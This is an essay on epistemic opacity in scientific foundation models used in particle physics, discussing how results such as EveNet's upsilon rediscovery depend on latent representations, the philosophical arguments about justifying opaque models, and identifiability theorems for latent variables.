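# Epistemic opacity in scientific foundation models: how latent representations can be checked when a physics result depends on them

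## Scientific foundation models and the points at which a physics result depends on them

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network that researchers train once on a broad body of scientific data and then adapt to many tasks. Particle physicists used to build a new network for each problem, such as recognising a certain kind of particle or reconstructing a mass. *OmniX* (Hallin, Kasieczka and Rose, 2026) describes the newer approach as a way to spread the computation needed for training over many uses. Most of the particle-physics models so far work on single jets, the sprays of particles that energetic quarks and gluons leave in a detector, though a few, including OmniX, handle whole collisions. Other fields have their own models, such as PolarBERT for neutrino telescopes, Walrus for fluids, and AstroCLIP for images and spectra of galaxies.

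Scientific foundation models arrive at their answers through internal numbers that have no agreed physical meaning, and no one can follow the computation step by step. Philosophers of science call this epistemic opacity. It matters because physicists now use the answers in measurements, searches and simulations, and a physicist who publishes a number with an uncertainty must be able to justify that uncertainty.

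Developers train such a model in two rounds. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its weights on a general task over a very large dataset. The task varies by model. *Predict before you train* (2026) uses classification, sorting about a billion jets into 200 jet classes and ten dataset-level ones, while OmniX combines classification with predicting the next item in a description of a collision. The backbone, which is the part of the network that all tasks share, computes a list of numbers for each input, called the latent representation. A small network on top of the backbone, the head, turns that list into the answer to one task. In the second round, fine-tuning, developers usually attach a new head for a new task and continue training on data for that task. Fine-tuning typically changes the backbone too, but only slightly. In *OmniLearned*, for example, Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025)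 set the backbone's learning rate at a fifth of the output layer's.

### One collision, from detector to significance

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, built EveNet, a model of whole collisions, and used it to rediscover the upsilon meson in real data from CMS, one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. The upsilon is a bottom quark bound to its antiquark, and it can decay into two muons. The team looked for upsilons whose muons emerge in the middle of a jet, where standard selections have difficulty finding them.

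A muon crossing the detector leaves electrical signals in successive layers. Conventional software joins these into a track and works out the muon's momentum, direction and charge. EveNet's input is therefore a list of reconstructed objects with their properties, which the backbone turns into a latent representation. The developers trained the network on 500 million simulated collisions, first to restore masked objects, and then also to identify the physical process behind a collision and reconstruct particles from the objects observed.

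Upsilons appear as a bump in the distribution of the combined mass of muon pairs. The mass ranges on either side of the bump, called sidebands, contain mostly background, meaning muon pairs from other sources. The team next fine-tuned the backbone and a generative head on 10,640 real collisions from the sidebands, then used the head to generate background collisions at masses inside the bump region. The generated muons did not have exactly the right combined mass and momentum balance, so the team corrected them. The median correction was 11.6%.

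A separate classifier built from decision trees then compared 1,692 real collisions from the bump region with the generated background. For a collision x, its score z estimates p_data / (p_data + p_bkg), where each p is a probability density. The real data are a mixture, a fraction μ of upsilons and the rest background, so p_data = μ p_signal + (1 − μ) p_bkg. A line of algebra gives the ratio of signal to background:

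ℓ(x) = ( z/(1 − z) − (1 − μ) ) / μ

Each collision enters the final mass spectrum with weight ℓ. The height of the bump above the fitted background gives the published median local significance of 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 in an earlier published analysis.

That significance depends heavily on the representation. When Hsu and colleagues ran the same architecture on the same data without pretraining, the significance fell to 1.5 and the correction to the generated muons rose to 74.4%. A slight mismatch between the generated and real background could also pass for signal, because the formula divides by the signal fraction μ. If μ were 10%, for example, raising a collision's score from 0.50 to 0.52 would raise its weight from 1 to 1.83. The team had a good control for this in pairs of muons with equal charge, which no upsilon decays into. When they ran the analysis on such pairs,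 the significance was compatible with zero.

### Five roles in an inference chain

The steps from detector signal to stated significance form an inference chain. Within this chain, a model can estimate a quantity, filter or weight events, provide a summary or likelihood, replace a simulator, or serve as an object that physicists search for new structure. A faulty representation harms the result differently in each of these roles.

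Estimation is the most direct use. *Celia* (2026), a study of simulated galaxy catalogues, cites AstroCLIP as a model from which simple heads recover redshifts. EveNet is applied to a more complex case, collisions that produce a pair of top quarks and two neutrinos that escape the detector. Its heads match the observed objects to their parent particles and infer the missing neutrino momenta. From the reconstructed directions, the team computes three spin-correlation coefficients and combines them into Δ = |C_kk + C_rr| − C_nn − 1, where a positive value indicates quantum entanglement. On simulated collisions, the relative precision reached 3.33%, compared with 5.26% in an earlier benchmark. If the representation slightly biases the neutrino momenta, the bias affects every event, and more data narrows the error bar without correcting the value. Hsu and colleagues varied the jet energies and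 the missing momentum to test stability, and found very little change. But they plotted the precision after subtracting its average over the variations, so the plot would not show an offset common to all of them.

Jet models have advanced furthest in selection. Physicists often need the jets that began with a bottom quark, and they discard the rest using a tagger, a classifier that scores each jet. Bhimji and colleagues fine-tuned OmniLearned on simulated jets from ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the collider. At a setting that keeps 70% of the bottom jets, their medium-sized model lets through one light jet in 1,853, while ATLAS's own tagger, trained on the same data, lets through one in 1,097. Pretraining accounts for only a little of the improvement, since the same architecture without it lets through one in 1,772.

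Physicists convert a count of selected jets into a production rate by dividing by the fraction of jets that the selection keeps, and that fraction usually comes at least partly from simulation. If the tagger kept 70% of bottom jets in simulation but only 63% in reality, for example, the measured rate would be 10% too low. In a search, such a mismatch more often reduces sensitivity. Bhimji and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they applied OmniLearned's pretrained outputs, without fine-tuning, to real CMS jets and looked for the roughly 0.1% that come from top quarks. The top-quark jets were detectable with every model size, but the larger models performed slightly worse, which the team attributes to imperfect simulation in the pretraining data.

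A model can also supply the statistical link between data and theory. Particle physicists usually reduce each event to one or two simple quantities, such as a mass, and compare histograms of real and simulated data, as the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) describes. Simulation-based inference extends this comparison to data with many dimensions by training networks on simulated examples. In one version, a network compresses the data into a short vector and a second network learns which parameter values go with which vectors. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) does this for catalogues of galaxy clusters, where nobody has a formula for the probability of the vector given the cosmological parameters. In another version, a classifier D learns to tell events simulated at a parameter value θ from reference events. With balanced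 classes, the ideal score is D = p(x|θ) / (p(x|θ) + p_ref(x)), so the odds D/(1 − D) equal the likelihood ratio p(x|θ)/p_ref(x). *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) explains how ATLAS's measurement of off-shell Higgs production depends on this relation.

The networks in these two examples are not clearly foundation models, but pretrained backbones are starting to be used in the same role. Bhimji and colleagues report that OmniLearn, the predecessor of OmniLearned, speeds up and stabilises the training of likelihood ratios. A summary that only loses information widens the intervals, but they remain valid if the simulator is right and the second network is accurate. An error in the likelihood itself is worse, because it can shift the best-fit value and also narrow the interval around it. The same happens when real data contain an effect that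 the simulator lacks. The calculation still returns an interval, but it is based on a summary vector that the simulations associate with a different parameter value.

Physics results can also depend on foundation models through simulation. Much of the computing in a collider experiment goes into simulating showers, the cascades of secondary particles that an energetic particle sets off in a calorimeter, the part of the detector that absorbs it and measures its energy. In *A Generalisable Generative Model for Multi-Detector Calorimeter Simulation*, Raikwar, Piórczynski and colleagues (2025) pretrained a shower generator, CaloDiT-2, on several detectors. It adapts to a new detector with up to 25 times less data and is now included in Geant4, the standard toolkit for simulating how particles interact with detectors. *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training*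 (2026) uses a wider variety of detectors, pretraining on 10,000 synthetic box-shaped calorimeters. These boxes cover two properties of a detector, the number of layers and the share of the energy that its sensors record, so the model has to learn the sideways spread of showers during fine-tuning. Physicists use shower width to tell photons from jets. If the fine-tuning data are too few to determine this width accurately, the error carries into every efficiency and background estimate made with the generator, and generating more showers does not reduce it.

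The most ambitious use of a scientific foundation model is to study the model itself. Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, suggest that these models "encode, in some fashion, a theory describing the physics data", and that physicists might extract it and find structure that traditional analysis missed. Das Bakshi, Hobbs and Kriesten (2025), in *Reusable theory representations for colliders*, give a small working example. They drew 100 random settings of the coefficients in a framework that extends the Standard Model with extra interaction terms, and simulated the resulting muon-pair spectra in 92 bins. They then trained a network to place spectra from the same setting close together and spectra from different settings far apart. Directions in the resulting space correlate with recognisable distortions of the spectra.

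The clusters alone are weak evidence, because the training rewarded separating those 100 settings. The correlation with kinds of distortion is better evidence, though it comes from one process at leading order with simplified uncertainties. Das Bakshi and colleagues warn that a learned representation can rely on spurious correlations with no physical content. In this use, physicists would report such a correlation as a discovery. They can check an estimate, a tagger or a simulated shower against known cases without examining the model's internals, but when they look for new structure within the model, the representation is the evidence and they have to interpret it.

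### Why the representation is hard to read

Training scores a network on its output and constrains the coordinates of its internal representation much less. Suppose the network's head applies a matrix W to a representation h, so that the output depends only on Wh. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, even though every number in the representation may have changed. Some network components act on each coordinate separately, which restricts these changes, in places to little more than reordering and rescaling. But nothing in this setup makes a given coordinate represent a physical quantity such as mass or energy.

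Directions can also overlap for physical reasons. In *Celia*'s embeddings of galaxy catalogues from one of the simulation suites, the direction tied to one setting for the energy output of accreting black holes overlaps with the directions of the cosmological parameters. A shift along that direction could therefore reflect a change in either the black hole setting or the cosmology.

A second difficulty is superposition. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* that a single neuron can take part in several concepts at once, so the concepts share the same few numbers. In an invented example, two numbers represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one concept is present at a time, a reader who knows the directions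 can tell which it is. But the first number responds to all three concepts, so plotting it against physical quantities mixes their effects. If all three concepts are present in equal strength, the vectors cancel and the representation is the same as when none is present. The scheme works only because the concepts rarely occur together in this way.

The internal features of a model trained on physics data can be harder to interpret than those of a language model, but the interpretations are easier to test. A researcher who studies a language model can collect the passages that activate a feature, read them, and guess what they have in common. The equivalent for a neutrino telescope is a list of light pulses with times, charges and sensor numbers, and Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues point out that these lack the familiar cues of text. But the physicist has detector measurements and, in simulation,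 the true values, so a guess about what a feature means can be stated as a quantitative claim and tested against them.

The simplest such test is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the network and fits a linear formula, ŷ = w·h + b, that predicts a known quantity y from the representation h. If the formula also predicts y well on cases left out of the fit, y is decodable.

The usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of y. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing ȳ. A bad probe can score below 0 on new cases.

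To show that the network's output depends on the quantity, a researcher has to change the quantity's value inside the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. A high R² does not show this dependence.

### What opacity means

The most widely cited definition of epistemic opacity is the philosopher Paul Humphreys's from 2009, which Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes in full. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Because this definition relates a process to a person at a particular time, the same network can be more opaque to one physicist than to another, and can be opaque today but not next year. Which elements are relevant can also depend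 on the person's purpose. Someone checking whether the 7.6 standard deviations are correct may need different facts from someone trying to build a better network.

People use "opacity" for at least three kinds of ignorance without distinguishing them. One is not knowing the code or the weights, perhaps because a company keeps them secret. Publishing them solves this problem, and Bhimji and colleagues have released their software and trained models.

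Opacity can also come from not understanding the computation. Anyone can now inspect the roughly 460 million weights of the largest version of OmniLearned without learning how it recognises a top quark. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine group this with secrecy and lack of training as "access opacity", because all three limit what a person can find out about the system itself. For physics, it seems better to treat secrecy separately because its remedies are so different.

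The remaining kind of opacity, which Facchini and Termine call link opacity, is not knowing how the model relates to the world. Their example is a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations bring about a disease. A decision tree that predicts the disease can be read line by line, but the biologist may understand the disease no better with it than with a deep network, because neither describes the mechanism. Conversely, Greif argues that a model with obscure workings can still give intelligible predictions. He adds that scientists have long accepted some obscurity inside their models, as long as it did not interfere with what the models represent.

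EveNet has gaps on both sides of this divide. Hsu and colleagues leave a detailed analysis of the latent space to future work, and they have not yet stress-tested the model under a substantial mismatch between simulation and data. Interpreting the latent space would not by itself fill the second gap, because a physicist who understood every step by which the backbone processes a simulated jet would still need detector data to find out whether real jets look like that.

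## Whether an opaque model can justify a physics result: the philosophical arguments

Humphreys held that most computations in modern science are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody has the time or memory to follow them. The largest version of OmniLearned, for example, has 460 million weights. A physicist doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need almost 15 years to use each weight once, and a network of this kind applies many of its weights again for every particle in a jet.

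Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, set out the sceptical argument that follows. They read Humphreys's "epistemically relevant elements" as the steps of a justification, like the steps of a proof. A justification is surveyable if a person can check all of it in a manageable amount of time. If a person must survey every step to have good reason to believe a result, and no one can survey a large computation, then no one has good reason to believe what it produces. The argument would apply to climate models and collider simulations as well as neural networks. Most philosophers who write about the problem reject the argument, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

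### Transparency in parts

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel objects to treating transparency as all or nothing. A programmer can study the code and logs after even the fastest run, so speed is not the real obstacle. Transparency also requires more than following every step, because someone can follow each line of a program without seeing how the lines work together.

Creel therefore separates three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, on a particular machine with particular data. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope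 and corrupt its data. Even a perfect understanding of the algorithm and the code would not reveal this, so experimenters use circuits that detect and repair the flips.

A physicist can trace how every neuron in a trained network responds to a given input, and knows the procedure that adjusted the weights. But nobody knows the rule the network learned, so the network lacks functional transparency. Creel reports that some physicists at the Large Hadron Collider called the prospect of such networks choosing which collisions to keep "a nightmare". The experiments keep about 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second, and nobody can check a discarded collision later to see whether the network was wrong.

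One of Creel's own examples suggests a limit to what transparency contributes. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, computed the same quantity with two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB, and found previously unnoticed coding errors. They discovered the errors by comparing outputs, which doesn't require seeing the code. Access to the code mattered afterwards, when they worked through details such as the accuracy of numerical integration to bring the programs into agreement. Comparing outputs works just as well when two pretrained backbones give different results for a jet, but there is no faulty line of code to correct.

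Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, contrasts failures of language models with air crashes. Engineers learn from a crash by working back from the wreckage and flight recorders to its cause, but an opaque model's failure may have no cause that anyone can identify with confidence. Physicists have one advantage over crash investigators because they can simulate the same particle jet again with one property changed. This helps them narrow down which inputs cause the error, but it doesn't explain why the network responds to those inputs as it does.

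### Reliability instead of transparency

Durán and Formanek do not require a survey. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine made a good cup today and is still there tomorrow, the next cup will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Likewise, a researcher has good reason to believe a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

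That reliability needs evidence of its own, and Durán and Formanek list four sources. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which identifies results that many different models share. The third is the history of similar methods, including their failures, and the fourth is expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself.

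The methods that certify a simulation could themselves be unreliable. Under Goldman's theory, the believer does not have to rule this out. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for trusting the methods, which fits how scientists behave, but they admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. In particle physics it often ends at something well measured, such as the upsilon, whose mass many experiments have determined by other means.

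Durán has since extended the view from simulations to other algorithms, but some of the support for it is weaker there. Physicists can verify a simulation's code against the equations they wrote down for it. A trained network has no such equations, so its developers can verify little more than the training software. Robustness is also weaker evidence when the models share their training data. All the sizes of OmniLearned were trained on the same imperfect simulations, so agreement between them would be poor evidence about real jets.

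It is also unclear whether the track record in the upsilon analysis belongs to EveNet's pretrained backbone, the backbone after fine-tuning, or the whole analysis. Each has a different history of success. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and they have not agreed on a solution.

Track records are too short to support the strongest claims physicists make. By convention, particle physicists announce a discovery at five standard deviations, which corresponds to one false alarm in about 3.5 million analyses of pure background. If n background-only trials produce no false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so establishing the five-standard-deviation rate from the record alone would take more than 10 million trials without a false alarm. The EveNet team's test on muon pairs of equal charge is one background-only trial. Physicists use a statistical model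 of the fluctuations to get from a few control tests to odds of millions to one, and they need a separate argument that this statistical model holds so far out in the tail.

### When the model only suggests a hypothesis

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity is often harmless because the result does not rest on the model. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, where they give reasons for accepting it.

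His clearest case is a theorem about knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature, σ. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. By measuring how strongly the network's error responded to each input, they found that three inputs did most of the work: a real number λ and the two parts of a complex number μ. From these they defined a new quantity, slope = Re(λ/μ), and made a first conjecture. They then constructed knots that violated it, and revised it into a theorem. For some constant c, every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

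|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where vol is the knot's hyperbolic volume and inj its injectivity radius, two other geometric quantities. The proof does not depend on the network in any way.

Duede's other case, which is closer to physics, is a neural network that predicted where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. It ranked a place with an aftershock above a place without one 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best theory. Researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. In Duede's view, the improved theory is justified by physical principles and its own agreement with data, so nobody needs to know whether the network represents shear stress.

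Duede grants that opacity does block justification when scientists present the output itself as the finding, as in protein-structure prediction. He says that accuracy on held-out data falls short of what most disciplines require, and that nobody has established another way to show that a network is reliable. This contradicts Durán and Formanek, and it matters a great deal for physics because a model's output enters the result in most of the roles it plays in an inference chain. The 7.6 standard deviations in the upsilon analysis, for example, depend on EveNet's output. Duede's argument covers a physicist who looks for new structure inside a model, provided that she then tests that structure by other means.

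Even then, the origin of a hypothesis can matter in physics, unlike in mathematics, where a proof is equally good however many attempts came before it. Suppose a model proposes 100 masses at which to look for a new particle, and physicists test each one at a level that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 tries. If there is no new particle, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Someone who saw only the successful test would greatly overrate it. Physicists therefore have to account for the number of candidates they tested or test the successful one again on fresh data.

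### What the network learned, and how it relates to the world

According to Greif, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how a model operates from what it represents, much as Facchini and Termine do. Boge considers ignorance of what a model represents characteristic of machine learning. A conventional simulation may be too complex to follow, but physicists know what its variables stand for because they build it from a description of the system. A neural network instead learns its features from data.

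Boge draws on a 2014 benchmark in which Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out simulated collisions that contained new particles. The inputs were either low-level measurements, such as momenta, or those measurements plus quantities that physicists construct, such as the masses of intermediate particles. Other methods depended heavily on the constructed quantities, but deep networks did almost as well without them, so they had evidently found something equivalent.

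Chang and colleagues later showed how to find out what a network had learned. They reweighted simulated data so that one quantity, such as a mass, had a flat distribution and carried no information, and then measured how far the network's performance fell. In one version of their example, removing the mass left the network unable to separate signal from background. In another, this happened only after they also removed a quantity related to the particles' angles. They did not need to inspect the weights, which supports Boge's claim that the two kinds of ignorance are separate.

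However, the method can only test quantities that someone thinks to remove. In a search for unknown particles, a network trained without labels might select collisions because of a feature that matches no existing concept, and Boge expects that scientists would struggle to understand such a discovery. The problem may not be specific to deep learning, since a large collection of decision trees can present it too.

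Even if a physicist finds out which feature a network uses, that feature might exist only in the simulation and not in nature. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan restates her earlier argument that the link between a model and the phenomenon it represents often matters more than the model's inner workings. She compares two image classifiers that use roughly the same method. One detects melanoma, and the other purports to tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The melanoma model provides more understanding. Since the two are about equally opaque, Sullivan attributes the difference to evidence outside the models. Doctors have independent evidence that the look of a mole indicates cancer, while the theory behind the other model is scientifically controversial.

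The upsilon result does well by this standard. Physicists already knew the particle's mass and its decay into two muons, so a bump at that mass has an explanation that doesn't depend on EveNet. A bump at an unexpected mass would lack that support, even if the same network gave it the same significance.

Sullivan now distinguishes this external problem of opacity from an internal one, which arises because nobody builds the dependencies in a network by hand. Researchers have to extract them afterwards and check that they match how the network works. Researchers who mapped which parts of a photograph mattered to the orientation classifier found that it relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle, although the theory at issue concerned facial structure. The example counts against separating the two problems too sharply, because examining the model exposed its weak link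 to the phenomenon.

Sullivan holds that the harm an error would do determines how much external and internal evidence is enough. Errors in collider physics rarely hurt anyone, but a false claim of a new particle could redirect years of work, while a mistaken rediscovery of the upsilon would do little harm. An opaque model puts the strength of the evidence itself in doubt. This makes it difficult for scientists to do what a common reply to such arguments recommends, which is to report how strong their evidence is and let others decide what to do with it.

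### Who answers for the result

No member of a large collaboration can check everything, so physicists also depend on each other. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes this dependence as trust, which, unlike reliance on an instrument, can be betrayed, for example by a colleague who fakes data. On the usual view, science can tolerate an opaque instrument as long as some trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it, but there is no such person for an essentially opaque model.

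Koskinen considers three possible solutions and finds that each conflicts with this picture of trust. Philosophers could settle for reliability, or broaden the notion of trust to include machines, but they would be ignoring why collaborations need trust. They could treat the model as a partial agent, but it cannot answer for anything it does. Or they could treat the scientist and the model as a single extended agent, but then the scientist would have to answer for workings she does not understand.

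Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, propose reserving the word "trust" for people and organisations and speaking only of "reliance" on models, so that it stays clear who is responsible. They also point out that a user of a foundation model relies on its developers' many decisions about data and training, and on the scientists who supplied the data, who had to trust one another. A physicist who fine-tunes OmniLearned likewise depends on the people who wrote and tuned its simulations. But making someone responsible does not give that person more insight, so Koskinen's problem remains.

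How serious the problem is depends on what the responsible expert has to understand. If the expert must understand the model's internal mechanism, nobody qualifies. But it may be enough to know when the model fails and how to detect the failure, as many users of complicated equipment do. In that case, a member of the EveNet team could qualify once the team has run the remaining stress tests.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, proposes that scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires that what the method does respond to the standards the field accepts. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist be able to explain, in the field's own terms, how the method reached its outcome. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying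 DNA, meets both conditions because biologists have benchmarks for each step and can explain how the steps lead to the product. A network that classifies scans by a mark unrelated to cancer fails the tracking condition. The tracing condition is in doubt when an alteration to a few pixels, too slight for a person to notice, changes a network's answer in a way nobody could have anticipated.

Ratti resists Humphreys's fear that machine learning will push people out of science, because control comes in degrees. Scientists can be unable to trace the learned representation and still control other important parts of the work. In the upsilon analysis, those parts include the choice of sidebands, the correction to the generated muons and the test on equal charges. Ratti adds that control does not guarantee success, since a method can be easy to trace and still be wrong. The tracking condition is also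 hard to apply, because a network that relies on an irrelevant mark can score very well until the mark disappears from the data.

### Instruments and checked proofs

Makers of mercury thermometers used the freezing and boiling points of water to fix the scale long before anyone had a correct theory of heat. A trained model can also be checked against known cases without a theory of how it works, but Bruynseels and colleagues find the comparison too narrow, given the many decisions and data sources behind a foundation model. A model also has far more inputs. A thermometer responds smoothly to one quantity, so a few fixed points settle the readings in between. Ten calibration points for each input would mean 10 measurements for a thermometer, but 10²⁰⁰ for a jet of 50 particles with four numbers each. Testing is still useful, because real jets fill only a tiny part of that space and networks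 often interpolate well within it. But the altered pixels show that a network's response can change abruptly between tested points, so physicists can't just assume that it varies smoothly.

In mathematics, by contrast, an opaque origin can be harmless, because a proof can be checked without understanding how it was found. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No human could survey all of it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the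 Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

This works because the core of the checker is a fairly small program, separate from the model, that people can inspect. It tests the proof itself, whereas a track record only covers proofs of the same kind. Passing is conclusive if the checker is sound and the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can confirm the second condition by reading the definitions.

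Some steps in physics have a checker of this sort. If a network produces a candidate solution to an equation, a conventional program can substitute it into the equation and measure the error. If the network predicts the flow of a fluid, the program can test whether mass is conserved, although a wrong flow can pass that test. Both checks apply to the individual output and can be done without understanding the network. But they only compare the output with equations, whereas a physics result is a claim about nature.

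The nearest equivalent for that claim is a measurement whose right answer physicists already know. The test on equal-charge muon pairs is an example, but it is a weaker check than Lean's. It tests a similar case rather than the result itself, it can pass by chance, and it assumes that the background behaves similarly in pairs of equal and opposite charge. Another experiment that found the same bump by a different method would be stronger evidence, but it could also be wrong. Physicists have to combine several fallible checks and argue that the checks would not all miss the same error.

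### The evidence that each position demands

Applied to the upsilon result, the positions ask for quite different evidence.

| Position | Evidence it demands | The upsilon result |
|---|---|---|
| Creel | Knowledge of the rule, the code or the particular run, depending on the purpose | Nobody knows the learned rule |
| Durán and Formanek | Signs that the method is reliable in this kind of use | It passed the equal-charge test, but has a short history |
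| Duede | An argument for the result that does not depend on the network | Available for the upsilon's existence, but not for the 7.6 standard deviations |
| Boge | An account of which features of the data the network uses | The team has left detailed analysis of the latent space for later |
| Sullivan | Independent evidence linking model and phenomenon, and a faithful account of the model's inferences, with more of both as the stakes rise | Strong outside evidence and low stakes |
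| Koskinen | A trustworthy person who understands the model and answers for it | The team can answer for the analysis, but cannot follow the backbone |
| Ratti | Conformity with the field's standards, and someone who can explain the outcome by them | Good for the steps around the backbone, poor inside it |
| Bruynseels and colleagues | A reliable model, and trustworthy people behind its data and training | Depends on the authors of the simulations as well as the team |

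Which demand matters most depends on the claim. A tagger with a well-measured efficiency on real jets would satisfy Durán and Formanek even if nobody could answer Boge's question about what it had learned, and that seems good enough for measuring a production rate. A well-measured efficiency would not be enough to show that the tagger's latent representation contains a new physical quantity, because a network can select jets with a known efficiency whether or not its internal numbers correspond to anything in nature.

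## When a latent variable can be identified with a physical quantity: theorems and model designs

A change to a network's latents can leave its output the same if the head changes to match. For example, suppose a network computes the latents (3, 4) for some input, and its head multiplies them by the weights (2, 1) and adds the results, so the output is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. A second network uses the sum of both numbers as its first latent, which gives (7, 4), and its head has the weights (2, −1), so its output is 2·7 − 1·4 = 10. If a and b are the first network's latents, the two networks give the same output for every input, because 2(a + b) − b = 2a + b. But if a is a mass and b an angle, the second network's first latent is a mass plus an angle, which is not a quantity in any physical theory.

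A linear probe would recover both a and b from either network, so this mixing does little harm if a physicist knows which quantities to look for. But if she hopes to find an unknown quantity, she has no target for the probe and needs some other reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

Statisticians call a latent variable identifiable if the data and the assumptions together fix it up to a harmless change, such as a change of units. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of data. They illustrate a failure with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so it is the same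 for μ = 1 and σ = 2 as for μ = 2 and σ = 4, and more tosses can't distinguish the two settings.

### What the theorems rule out

The simplest case is data x that are a linear mixture As of independent latents s. If the latents are Gaussian, any rotation of them fits the data equally well, but if they aren't, independent component analysis can recover them up to order, sign and scale. A mixture of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can find the latents by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the data.

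Independence is no longer enough to identify the latents when the mixing x = f(s) can be almost any smooth function, as neural networks allow. The mathematician Georges Darmois showed this in 1952 with a construction that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in 1999. Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, the construction defines a new variable as the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. For example, x₁ could be a child's height and x₂ the child's weight, so that the new variable is the child's weight percentile among children of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine the child's weight. Height and this percentile could therefore be mistaken for the true independent latents. But an analyst could start with weight instead, or with nearly any other smooth function of height and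 weight, and construct a variable independent of it in the same way.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for two or more independent latents z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. If z₁ and z₂ follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, a rotation by 45 degrees is one such function, because (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are again independent and have the same distribution as before. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones. A process that generates data from z and another that starts from f(z) can therefore produce identical data. If a method uses only the data and finds the right latents for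 one process, each of those latents is a mixture of all the latents of the other.

The team then trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven image datasets with known true factors. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

The theorem does not rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure the theorem does not account for, and that some models may converge on the right solution. This requires the method's built-in assumptions to match the way nature generates the data, which a physicist can check only for quantities that are already known.

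The theorem also concerns unlabelled data, whereas many jet models train on labels. Labels constrain a representation, but they can't distinguish the two networks in the two-latent example, because both give the same output for every input.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

One remedy is to use the data's structure over time. If the latents are independent processes, each depending on its own past, then the current value of one must also be independent of every earlier value of the others. A false decomposition usually can't satisfy all these extra conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that the latents are identifiable up to their order and an increasing or decreasing function of each, provided there is enough dependence over time and the distributions are far enough from Gaussian. A network might then store a temperature or its logarithm, but not a blend of temperature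 and pressure.

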